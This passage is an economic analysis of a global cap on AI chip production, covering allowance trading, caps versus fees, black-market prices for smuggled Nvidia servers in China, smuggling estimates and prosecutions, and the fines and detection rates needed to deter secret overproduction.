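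In their model, a company chooses how many computations *x* to use. More computations reduce a model's errors, which the model represents as 1/*x*^*k*, but each computation costs *a*. Without the scheme, the company's best choice is

*x = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))*

With the scheme, each computation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for *b*. The best choice becomes

*x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))*

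which is always smaller if *b* is above zero. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.01, for example, the company uses 10 units of computing without the scheme. If an allowance sells for 0.03, it uses 5.

But the second formula leaves out the number of allowances. Bornstein and Bedi take the trading price as given, whereas in a real market it would depend on how many allowances the government issued. Suppose every company in the example received 10 allowances and, at a price of 0.03, wanted to use only 5. All of them would want to sell and nobody would buy, so the price would fall to zero and each would go back to using 10. The price would be 0.03 only if the government issued 5 allowances per company.

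This also weakens the finding that companies can end up better off. A single company with 10 allowances gains by selling 5 of them at 0.03. If all the companies are alike and each has 5, none can sell any and all are worse off than without the scheme, leaving aside any benefit from lower emissions.

The benchmark formula also doesn't fix the total number of allowances. A company that uses more computing receives more allowances, so one with exactly benchmark efficiency and an adjustment factor of one always has enough for the computing it already does. Governments could scale everyone's allowances down to a fixed total, but unless they do, the scheme rewards efficiency more than it limits computing.

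The AI Futures Project would also consider trading, but only for ordinary consumer chips. If production of phones and computers were heading for about twice its current level, Plan A would allow either a cap on those chips with tradable quotas, or a redesign that made them useless for training AI, in which case they would need no limit.

### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

Governments could charge makers a fee for each chip instead of limiting the number, and let buyers decide how many to buy. If everyone knew how buyers would react, the two policies would have the same result. At an elasticity of one, a $40,000 fee raises the price to $80,000 and cuts sales to 10 million, as the example cap does.

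The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice between a cap and a fee matters when governments are unsure how the market will respond. The example cap leaves the price uncertain, between about $57,000 and $160,000. A $40,000 fee sets the price at $80,000 but leaves the quantity uncertain, as buyers might take 14 million chips at an elasticity of one half or 5 million at an elasticity of two. Governments have to judge whether an unexpected price or an unexpected quantity would do less harm.

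Weitzman's answer depends on two slopes. One is how quickly the value of an extra chip to buyers falls as they get more chips, here *c*. The other is how quickly the harm from an extra chip rises, here *h*. If both change along straight lines and the uncertainty concerns what chips are worth to buyers, then

*expected advantage of a fee = (variance of the uncertainty ÷ 2c²) × (c − h)*

The fee is better if *c* is larger than *h*, and the cap is better if *h* is larger.

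Suppose the value of an extra chip falls by $4,000 for every additional million chips, and governments typically misjudge that value by $20,000. Under a fee, output would miss its target by about 5 million chips. The fee is better by about $37.5 billion a year if the harm from an extra chip rises by only $1,000 per million chips, but the cap is better by about $75 billion a year if the harm rises by $10,000 per million.

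Nobody has measured this second slope for AI chips. Economists often favor a fee for carbon dioxide because one year's emissions are less than 2 percent of what people have emitted since 1850, so a year of unexpectedly high emissions changes the total little. This argument is weaker for chips, because an unexpected 4 million would be a large addition to 20 million already in use. People who fear that AI becomes dangerous once a developer has a certain amount of computing power also have reason to prefer a cap, because they expect harm to rise steeply near that point. People who think each chip adds a similar small risk should lean toward a fee.

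Under a treaty, a limit on quantities would also be easier to verify than a fee. Inspectors can count chips at a few factories, but they would struggle to confirm that a government was not quietly refunding the fee to its own companies through subsidies.

Weitzman's comparison also assumes that governments set the number or the fee once and don't correct it as they learn. A cap with a safety valve corrects part of the error automatically. Governments auction permits for 10 million chips but promise to sell more if the price of a chip, including the permit, reaches a set level, such as $120,000. At an elasticity of one or two, the price stays below that level in the first year and governments sell no extra permits. At an elasticity of one half, the price would have reached $160,000, so governments sell about 1.5 million extra permits to hold it at $120,000.

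But if demand kept growing, a valve with a fixed trigger price would gradually replace the cap with a fee. If demand rose by 40 percent a year at an elasticity of one, the price would reach $120,000 in the third year. By the fourth, governments would have to allow about 18 million chips, nearly twice the cap, to hold the price at that level. They could raise the trigger price each year, or limit the number of extra permits, as a group of northeastern American states does in its carbon market. With a reserve of 1 million permits and an elasticity of one half, the first-year price would be about $132,000, and output could not exceed 11 million chips.

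## Judging the incentive to smuggle from black-market prices

No matter how governments share out the chips, some buyers will go without, and some of those will pay others to break the rules. The best evidence of how much they might pay comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has met part of the resulting unmet demand. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling the restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there can quote prices to reporters.

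### Prices from 2023 to December 2026

In June 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen offered small numbers of Nvidia's A100, a chip launched in 2020, for $20,000 each, double the usual price (The Japan Times, 2023). A year later, more than 70 distributors openly advertised Nvidia products, and some sold eight-chip servers for around $300,000, according to Semafor. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reports that smuggled chips became so plentiful in 2024 that Chinese data centers charged less for using them than American data centers did.

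Newer servers cost more. In July 2025 a server with eight B200s sold for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the standard price, according to DIGITIMES's *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*. Its successor, the B300, began shipping that September. The table follows its price through six further reports:

- Pan, Mo and Chen (2026), in *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China*, relied on four industry sources.
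- OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* summarizes Financial Times interviews with traders.
- 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* is an October investigation by a Chinese business magazine, known in English as Caijing.
- Downing gave a price in early November.
- Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, gave one in late November.
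- 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, relayed the latest figure from the South China Morning Post.

| When | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–$490,000) | DIGITIMES |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan (about $560,000) | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | Pan and colleagues |
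| June 2026 | B300 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | OODA Loop |
| September 2026 | B300 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | 财经杂志 |
| October 10, 2026 | B300 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 财经杂志 |
| Early November 2026 | B300 | $2.8 million | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | up to $3.4 million | Ferreira |
| Early December 2026 | B300 | $3 million | 方 |

Most of these are asking prices from a few dealers. By December, resellers in Shenzhen said that B300 servers had been out of stock for some time and that buyers in a hurry had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. There may therefore have been very few sales at the quoted $3 million.

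Rents give another reason for caution. In April a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, so a year's rent came to about a third of the purchase price. For that ratio to hold at a price of $3 million, Chinese rents must have nearly tripled since April, to about twice the American level. That could have happened, but the only recent change 方 reports is a rise of nearly 10 percent since mid-November. Buyers may also be paying for security because they expect tighter restrictions.

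The black-market premium also depends on the lawful price, which sources disagree about. Pan and colleagues put an American B300 server at $550,000 in April, up from about $500,000 in late 2025. OODA Loop gives about $400,000. Ferreira describes the Chinese price as five to six times the American one, which implies $570,000 to $680,000. Some of the difference may come from how each server is equipped. In late 2025, the premium was either 12 or 40 percent, depending on which lawful price is used. At a black-market price of $3 million, the choice matters less, since the gap is about $2.5 million per server either way.

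Even the correct list price can make the incentive to smuggle look too large, because Nvidia has been charging less than its chips are worth. At the late-November American rent of $7.19 per chip per hour, a server with eight B300s in constant use would earn about $504,000 a year. With the running costs, interest rate and loss of value assumed earlier, that income would justify paying about $1.1 million for the server. Anyone who bought one for $550,000 could have made a large profit lawfully by renting it out. Smuggling it added about $1.9 million to its value, less than the $2.45 million difference between the black-market and list prices.

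### What the premium pays for

A smuggler has to recover the price of the server and the cost of transport and middlemen, and sometimes loses the goods. Let *c* be the lawful price, *t* the cost of transport and middlemen, *q* the chance of losing a server, and *F* the further cost of punishment when that happens. Smugglers then break even at

*price = (c + t + q × F) ÷ (1 − q)*

Whatever buyers pay above this is scarcity rent, and it goes to the people who can get chips when others can't.

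Suppose the server costs $550,000, transport and middlemen cost $50,000, smugglers lose one server in ten, and each loss brings a punishment they would pay $1 million to avoid. The break-even price is about $778,000. For risk alone to explain a price of $3 million, they would have to lose 60 percent of their servers, or be willing to pay $21 million to avoid the punishment. Nobody has reported losses near 60 percent. So most of the premium in late 2026 was probably scarcity rent, although a seller facing years in prison might well pay more than $1 million to avoid it.

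We can roughly break down an actual price using the terms that 财经杂志 collected. A September 8 contract offered B300 servers for 10.3 million yuan each, including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. Servers in stock cost more than 15 million yuan that month.

| Part of the price in September 2026 | Million yuan |
|---|---|
| American price of $550,000 | 3.7 |
| Value-added tax of 13 percent | 1.2 |
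| One middleman's fee | 0.03 |
| Rest of the price for later delivery | 5.4 |
| Extra for a server in stock | at least 4.7 |

The 5.4 million yuan has to cover transport, payments to other middlemen, the sellers' risks and their profit. The tax could be lower than the table shows, since that figure is based on the assumption that sellers paid tax on the full price.

People who provided simple help earned little. One middleman expected about $5,000 for finding a server, or 0.2 percent of its price, and Semafor mentions a student who received $600 for carrying six chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. Almost anyone could offer to introduce a buyer to a seller, and former restaurant owners and gold dealers were doing so. Neither of the two such middlemen the magazine follows earned anything from B300s. Most of the profit went to companies outside China that could obtain the servers,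 much as quota holders would collect the rent under a cap.

Buyers pay the extra 4.7 million yuan for a server in stock partly to be certain of getting it. Suppose a seller promises a server for 7 million yuan, but others will pay 13 million when it arrives. The contract sets a penalty of 30 percent, or 2.1 million, for selling it to someone else, so the seller still gains 3.9 million by breaking the promise. According to one middleman, many sellers did so. A court may not enforce a contract for smuggled goods, so the buyer can't count on receiving the refund and penalty.

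If buyers expected to lose their whole payment when a deal failed, the September prices suggest that they expected about three deals in ten to fail. If they expected to get half their money back, they expected nearly one in two to fail. Both estimates are rough because the prices come from different dealers. But by not enforcing black-market contracts, governments clearly add a lot to the cost of buying there, even without inspections.

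### Why a higher premium can be good news and bad news

The black-market price of a B300 server nearly doubled between late 2025 and April 2026. Sources interviewed by Pan and colleagues blamed a crackdown on smuggling, especially the March prosecution of a founder of the server maker Supermicro. If they are right, the rising premium was a sign that enforcement was working. But it also raised the reward for each server that still got through. Based on the American prices Pan and colleagues report, the gap between the American and black-market prices grew from about $60,000 to $475,000 per server.

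Demand was rising too. Three Chinese AI developers reported that use of their models grew as much as six- or sevenfold between December and the following February and March. More demand and less supply both raise the price, so a regulator also needs to know how many chips are arriving. Between late 2025 and December 2026, the price rose by a factor of about 5.4. If the price elasticity of demand were one, that rise would imply 81 percent fewer smuggled servers if demand stayed the same, 44 percent fewer if it tripled, and no change if it grew by a factor of 5.4.

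In November a new US rule widened the premium, though no smugglers were caught. The rule barred renting chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centers, so some of those companies looked for chips in China instead. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers abroad offered thousands of B300s within days. Rents for the B300 rose in China and slipped in the United States.

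China's own import restrictions have a similar effect. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*, reported the first small shipments of lawful chips in September, but they were evidently too few to stop the B300's price from rising.

*The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), by the economists Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman, analyzes how enforcement affects such markets, using drugs as an example. In their model, many sellers compete, so the price just covers their costs, including punishment and whatever they spend on avoiding it. Tougher enforcement raises those costs and therefore the price. If the elasticity of demand is below one, buyers then spend more in total on the illegal good.

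Suppose a black market sells 100,000 chips a year at $100,000 each, for a total of $10 billion, and enforcement doubles the price.

| Elasticity | Chips sold | Sellers' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 71,000 | $14.1 billion |
| 1 | 50,000 | $10 billion |
| 2 | 25,000 | $5 billion |

Enforcement reduces the number of chips in every row, but at an elasticity of one half the black market takes in $4.1 billion more. In the economists' model, sellers use up all of this extra revenue on hiding, replacing lost goods and bearing punishment, so their profit doesn't rise. The economists count the revenue used up this way as a cost to society and conclude that such enforcement is worthwhile only if each unit of the good does a lot of harm. They also argue that taxing a legal good can reduce its use more cheaply than banning it. But if only a few sellers have access to the goods, as seems true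 of B300s, much of the extra revenue is profit, which they can spend on bribes or larger operations.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for smuggled chips. It is probably higher than for AI computing as a whole, because a Chinese company can instead rent chips, buy them from Huawei or use older ones. When a government closes off one of these alternatives, buyers of smuggled chips become less sensitive to price. The November rule may therefore have moved the market closer to the case in the first row of the table.

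### How many chips smugglers have moved

The first widely used estimate came from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10 percent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year. The estimate came from thousands of simulations that scaled up the known cases, with separate assumptions for small resellers and large cloud companies. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

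In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing capacity but only 3 percent of the world's. It is also close to what the developer xAI had at the time, so smuggling a small share of the world's computing capacity can be enough to equip a leading AI company.

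Epoch AI combined two calculations. The first starts with about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, that went missing outside China according to indictments and press investigations. Epoch lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the likely number of dealers inside China in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each likely sold per year (about 200 to 12,000). After an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, it gives about 700,000.

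The two results are closer than one would expect given their wide 90 percent intervals, which run from 180,000 to 1.6 million and from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Both draw on some of the same press reports. Averaging them narrows the combined interval, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. A third estimate, 452,000 H100-equivalents by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds little independent support because it starts from the CNAS figure.

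Two cases, Supermicro and the smaller Megaspeed case, account for nearly 90 percent of the documented total. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could locate about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the rest went to China, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a study by an American research group, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China. The study counts only chips named in six months of records and says its findings almost certainly understate diversion.

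The biggest unknown is how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI assumes that about 25 percent comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. If the true share were 10 percent, the estimate based on missing chips would be about two and a half times as large. Even if 25 percent is right, a smuggler's detection probability, the chance that someone discovers and proves the violation, must be lower, because Epoch AI also counts press reports and unproven charges. If authorities prove one reported case in three, that probability is about 8 percent.

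In Epoch AI's median estimates, the computing capacity of smuggled chips tripled from 2024 to 2025, mostly because the chips got better. The number of chips rose by only about two thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000. Smugglers take much the same risk with an old server as with a new one, so they have good reason to choose the most powerful. Japanese carmakers responded to their export limit in a similar way, by shipping more expensive cars.

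No comparable estimate exists for 2026. Reports of empty shelves suggest that smugglers delivered fewer B300s than buyers wanted, but nobody has shown that the total number of smuggled chips fell.

### Prosecutions and penalties

Smugglers earned large profits even before prices rose sharply. Epoch AI lists three big sales of H100s from around 2024 at roughly $50,000 per chip. It gives the original cost for two of them, which implies markups of 28 and 106 percent. CNAS estimated that smugglers made $140 million from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had $55 million a year to enforce all American export controls.

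The Supermicro prosecution is the largest so far. In March 2026, prosecutors accused the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the former sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. Officers arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that most of the rest did too.

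Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, and the court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left Supermicro's board. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

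Other cases have followed. Taiwan indicted nine people in August, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). In early October, American prosecutors charged a Californian with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

Some smuggling attempts failed before any chip left the country. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes a $170 million order for 750 servers, most of which allegedly needed an export license. One company's internal checks stopped the order. Such failures raise smugglers' costs but aren't counted in estimates of how many chips arrived.

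The bureau announced almost $420 million in penalties and forfeitures related to semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026, but two companies accounted for more than 80 percent of that, and neither case involved AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million for unlawfully shipping chipmaking equipment worth $126 million, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology.

Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the value of its goods. At the same ratio, the fine for a $550,000 server would be $1.1 million. In December the gap between the American and Chinese prices was about $2.45 million, so a smuggler who only had to pay the fine would still profit even if the authorities discovered every sale. Much of the deterrence must therefore come from prison and the forfeiture of profits. These penalties also come late, since Sun will be sentenced more than two years after the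 deliveries named in the indictment.

Enforcement is growing. Congress gave the bureau $44 million more, and the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the number of people working on export controls. The requested $450 million is still small compared with the trade and would buy 150 B300 servers in Shenzhen at December's prices.

### Used chips as a source of supply

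Old chips have also become much more expensive in China. A used A100 server cost about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 and up to 600,000 by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. If the server holds eight chips, the higher price is about $11,000 per chip, slightly more than a new A100 usually cost in 2023. Buyers also turned to modified gaming cards. The price of Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that the controls cover, rose from 50,000 to as much as 130,000 yuan.

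The A100 server tripled in price while the B300 server doubled. Running costs explain part of the difference. Suppose an old chip rents for $1.00 an hour, of which $0.70 pays for electricity and other running costs. If scarcity raises the rent to $1.60, the owner's share triples from $0.30 to $0.90. Running costs take up a much smaller share of a new chip's rent, so the same percentage rise in rent raises its value by a smaller percentage. Old chips also stay in use longer when new ones are scarce.

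Under a global cap, a government would have to decide whether owners may resell old chips. As with quotas, resale moves chips to the buyers who will pay most, and a ban gives people a reason to break the law. If an old chip is worth $20,000 to its owner and $35,000 to a newcomer, banning the resale of a million such chips would create a $15 billion incentive to sell them illegally. Allowing resale would remove most of that incentive.

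Governments would still want to know where the chips went. CNAS recommends that owners notify the authorities when they export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership, and that designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Under a cap, governments could use the same measures to keep a register of used chips up to date. Sellers would have little reason to avoid the register if reporting a sale was easy and free. But if governments also charged owners a levy on the rise in rents, an unregistered chip would be worth more than a registered one, and the black market would return.

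High used prices would also make it expensive to take chips out of service. A100 servers were worth three times their late-2025 price by the following summer, so a buyback of the kind David Krueger proposes would need to offer a price that followed the market.

### What would be different under a global cap

American export controls leave plenty of lawful chips in other countries. A smuggler can buy a B300 server there for about $69,000 per chip and sell it in China for up to $375,000 per chip. Under the example cap, a lawful chip costs $80,000 everywhere, so carrying it to another country brings no profit unless that country has its own restrictions.

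The black-market premium would then be close to zero, or even negative, because an illegal chip comes without a warranty and its buyer risks losing it. Yet a factory that secretly made a chip for $10,000 could sell it for almost $80,000. The difference between the market price and the cost of production is therefore a better measure of the incentive to cheat, and penalties for factories would have to outweigh that difference. A regulator who looked only at the premium would wrongly conclude that nobody had a reason to cheat.

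Enforcement would also be less likely to increase the reward for cheating. Suppose illegal factories add 500,000 chips to the 10 million lawful ones. At an elasticity of one, the price is about $76,200. If inspectors close all those factories, the price rises to $80,000, and the reward for the next illegal chip grows by only about 6 percent. In China, smuggled B300s had no lawful supply to compete with, so a crackdown could help double their price. The result of Becker, Murphy and Grossman therefore applies mainly to outright bans, such as a halt in all chip production once the remaining chips became scarce enough.

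Chinese prices are a better guide to a cap that also limits who may own chips, as Plan A would. Buyers without a license would have to persuade a licensed owner to sell, so they would pay at least $80,000 plus compensation for the risk. The Chinese experience suggests some would pay several times the lawful price. It also suggests licensed cloud companies would need closer inspection than small resellers, since two large cases account for most of the known diversion.

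Secretly making a chip would add to the world's supply, but diverting an existing one to an unlicensed buyer would not. A government that wants to slow AI development everywhere should therefore worry more about hidden production, while one that wants to keep chips from particular users should worry more about diversion. Either government would probably have less information about the black market than there is about China's today, because dealers would have good reason to stop quoting prices to reporters if every country banned the trade.

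## Setting penalties that deter secret overproduction

Under the example cap, a factory that secretly makes a chip for $10,000 can sell it for nearly $80,000. Inspectors won't find every such chip, so the penalty for those they find has to make up for those they miss.

### How large the fine must be

The usual method for setting penalties that deter comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. In Becker's model, people break the law if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives, after accounting for the punishment and the chance of receiving it.

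Let *V* be the market price of a chip, *C* its production cost, *p* the detection probability and *F* the fine per illegal chip. The maker pays *C* in any case. If nobody detects the chip, the maker sells it for *V*. If the authorities detect it, they seize the chip or the money from its sale, and also collect *F*. The expected profit is

*(1 − p) × V − C − p × F*

so cheating does not pay if

*F > ((1 − p) × V − C) ÷ p*

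The table gives the smallest sufficient fine per chip at the three first-year prices estimated earlier, for elasticities of two, one and one half.

| Detection probability | Price $56,600 | Price $80,000 | Price $160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $409,000 | $620,000 | $1,340,000 |
| 25% | $130,000 | $200,000 | $440,000 |
| 50% | $37,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 |
| 80% | $1,600 | $7,500 | $27,500 |

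At a price of $80,000 and a detection probability above 87.5 percent, seizure alone is enough and no fine is needed.

A fine fixed in dollars would soon be too small. If demand grew by 40 percent a year at an elasticity of one, the price would reach $220,000 in the fourth year, and the fine needed to deter overproduction at a 25 percent chance of detection would rise from $200,000 to $620,000. A law could avoid this by setting the fine at a multiple of the current market price. Three times the price is enough at a 25 percent chance of detection, and nine times is enough at 10 percent, however high the price goes.

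### Why better detection does more than bigger fines

Becker's reasoning seems to favor rare, enormous fines. If offenders care only about the average punishment, a government can save money on policing by halving the probability of detection and doubling the fine. The fine costs society little, because it only moves money from the offender to the treasury.

But a company can't pay more than it owns. One with $1 billion in assets that secretly makes 100,000 chips can pay at most $10,000 per chip, whatever the law says. Rearranging the formula gives the detection probability that governments need when the fine has an upper limit:

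*p > (V − C) ÷ (V + F)*

| Largest fine the company can pay, per chip | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| nothing | 87.5% |
| $10,000 | 78% |
| $100,000 | 39% |
| $500,000 | 12% |
| $1 million | 6.5% |

The largest companies could pay large fines. According to Epoch AI, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that aren't state-owned. But if Nvidia made a million illegal chips and had a 10 percent chance of being caught, deterring it would take a fine of $620 billion, about two years of its operating profit at the latest quarter's rate. Once fines reach the limit of what a company can pay, only better detection adds to deterrence.

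Even when the company can pay the fine, raising the detection probability deters cheating more than raising the fine by the same proportion, because it makes both the fine and seizure more likely. At 25 percent detection and a $200,000 fine, a company that cheats loses an average of $70,000 per chip to fines and seizure. Raising the fine by a tenth adds $5,000 to that loss, while raising the detection probability by a tenth adds $7,000.

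Governments could require each maker to pay a deposit before it receives a license. To cover the penalty for 100,000 illegal chips with a 25 percent chance of detection, the deposit would have to be $20 billion. Nvidia could afford this, but a small designer probably could not, so deposits would tend to keep newcomers out.

### The gain from one unreported wafer

Foundries count their output in wafers, and each wafer yields several chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 needs two logic dies of about 800 square millimeters each, that roughly 60 percent of such dies work, and that packaging then succeeds 65 to 95 percent of the time. About 62 dies of this size fit on a wafer. With a packaging success rate of 80 percent,

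*62 dies × 60% ÷ 2 dies per chip × 80% ≈ 15 chips per wafer*

At $70,000 per chip, one unreported wafer brings a profit of about $1.05 million, while Epoch AI puts the price of the wafer at only $17,000. A fine of a few times the wafer's price would therefore not deter overproduction. If 25 percent of unreported wafers were detected, the fine would have to be about $3 million per wafer to deter it.

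A foundry could hide a few wafers fairly easily, because AI chips used only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI's methodology for its data on chip components. Most of the rest went into other products, such as phones. Extra memory would be harder to hide, because most of the world's high-bandwidth memory already goes into AI chips. A dishonest foundry would have to get it from another company, which would want a share of the profit and could later report the scheme.

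Makers could also cheat by reporting good chips as faulty. Suppose they package 12.5 million chips and tell inspectors that 80 percent work, which is the 10 million allowed. If 85 percent really work, they have 625,000 chips to sell secretly, for about $47 billion. These chips cost almost nothing extra to make, so the incentive to cheat is even stronger than the formula's estimate.

### Taking away quotas and punishing managers

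Governments can also punish a maker by reducing its future quota. If quota is free, each chip it allows earns the maker $70,000. To match a $200,000 fine, governments would have to cut the maker's future quota by about three chips for each illegal chip, and to match a $620,000 fine, by about nine. If makers buy permits at auction for $40,000 each, they keep only $30,000 per chip, and the cuts would have to be about seven and 21 chips. One advantage of free quota over auctions is therefore that makers have more to lose.

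The threat of losing its quota does little to deter a company that is close to bankruptcy or that expects governments to abandon the cap soon. If governments cancel the quotas they take, lawful supply shrinks. If they give them to competitors, the competitors have a reason to report cheating, but also to make false accusations.

The threat of losing a license deters small violations better than a fine per chip. Suppose each secret batch of 1,000 chips has a 2 percent chance of discovery. One batch brings an expected profit of about $68 million before any fine. A fine of $200,000 per chip reduces this by only $4 million on average, so the maker would go ahead. If the maker would also lose a license worth $10 billion, the average penalty would be over $200 million, and even one batch would lose money on average. But governments might hesitate to close a company as important as TSMC over 1,000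 chips, and a company that knew this would not take the threat seriously.

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the managers who ordered the extra chips may have collected bonuses for the profit. Suppose a manager expects a $5 million bonus and would have to return it if inspectors discovered the scheme. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, only a punishment that the manager considers worse than losing another $45 million would deter them. Few managers could pay such a fine, and their company might secretly reimburse them.

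A company could not serve a prison sentence for its managers. Becker measures the cost of prison to an offender as lost earnings plus the value of lost freedom, so a given sentence usually costs well-paid managers more than other people. Prison also costs taxpayers money, which is a reason to use fines first and add prison where fines are not enough. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors have so far charged three people but not the company.

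### Why members of a cartel cheat

The earlier example of five chip designers showed that each member of a cartel gains by secretly producing more than agreed. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) examines how the other members can detect and stop this.

Large designers gain less from cheating because each extra chip they sell lowers the price of their lawful chips. At an elasticity of one, a designer with half the market would lose about $40,000 this way for each extra chip, while a designer with 5 percent would lose only $4,000. A foundry without quotas would lose nothing, and it would also have idle production lines. Governments should therefore expect small designers and foundries to be more tempted than the market leader.

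Stigler considers inspection of output, combined with fixed market shares, the ideal way to police a cartel, unless inspection is expensive or ineffective. Illegal cartels usually can't use this method because it leaves records, but governments enforcing a cap could. Without inspection, cartel members have to guess from lost sales whether a rival is secretly cutting prices. One of Stigler's calculations assumes that there are four sellers and that 95 percent of customers normally stay with their supplier. If there are 20 buyers, a cheat can take extra sales equal to about 11 percent of its own usual total from each rival before that rival becomes suspicious, compared with only about 3 percent if there are 200 buyers.

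Chance has more influence when there are few buyers. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 almost certainly means the die is unfair. AI chip designers have a few very large customers, so a rival's sudden success would be weak evidence of cheating.

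Stigler also points out that a cartel with weak enforcement has to keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members have little reason to cheat. Governments with weak enforcement would similarly have to choose a looser cap. The highest price at which cheating still doesn't pay is

*V = (C + p × F) ÷ (1 − p)*

If the largest fine that makers can pay is $100,000 per chip and the chance of detection is 25 percent, the price must stay below about $46,700 to deter secret overproduction. At an elasticity of one, the tightest cap that governments could enforce is then about 17 million chips, well above the 10 million in the example. With a 50 percent chance of detection, they could enforce a cap as low as 6.7 million. With a 10 percent chance, the highest safe price is $22,200, which is below the price without a cap, so governments could not enforce any binding cap with these penalties.

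### Whether a fall in price could reveal hidden chips

Extra chips lower the market price, so a regulator might hope to detect them from the price, without visiting a factory. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyzes a cartel that relies on price alone. Its members can see the market price but not each other's output or the exact state of demand. If the price falls below an agreed trigger, they all compete normally for a fixed period before restricting output again.

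With the right trigger price and a long enough punishment, no member cheats. Price wars still break out occasionally, because weak demand can also push the price below the trigger. The members know that weak demand is the cause, but they carry out the punishment anyway because cheating would become profitable if they stopped punishing low prices.

A chip regulator would find price just as ambiguous. Suppose unexpected changes in demand typically move the chip price by 10 percent in either direction, while hidden output of 500,000 chips would lower it by about 5 percent. An alarm set to go off when the price fell more than 10 percent below forecast would do so in about 16 percent of years without cheating and 30 percent of years with it. If regulators had put the chance of cheating at 10 percent, an alarm would raise their estimate to only about 17 percent. Cheats would have to make 2.5 million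 extra chips to lower the price by 20 percent, a drop that would be hard to explain by chance.

Real forecasts may well miss by more than 10 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes a surge in demand for TSMC's most advanced wafers that caught the company unprepared. Rental prices would be even less useful, since 500,000 extra chips would add less than 2 percent to the 30 million in use after the first year. Rents can also fall for political reasons, as they did in late November 2026 after a new American rule. An unexpected price is therefore a reason to look more closely at factory records, but it can't prove a violation or identify who committed it.

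Governments also couldn't copy the punishment in Green and Porter's model, because cartel members punish each other by producing more, which a cap forbids. Cutting every maker's quota could raise the industry's profits. If the price elasticity of demand is one, lowering the cap from 10 million to 9 million chips leaves revenue at $800 billion and saves $10 billion in production costs. A collective penalty would have to take money instead, perhaps from every maker's deposit, and would often punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

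### What researchers know about the chance of detection

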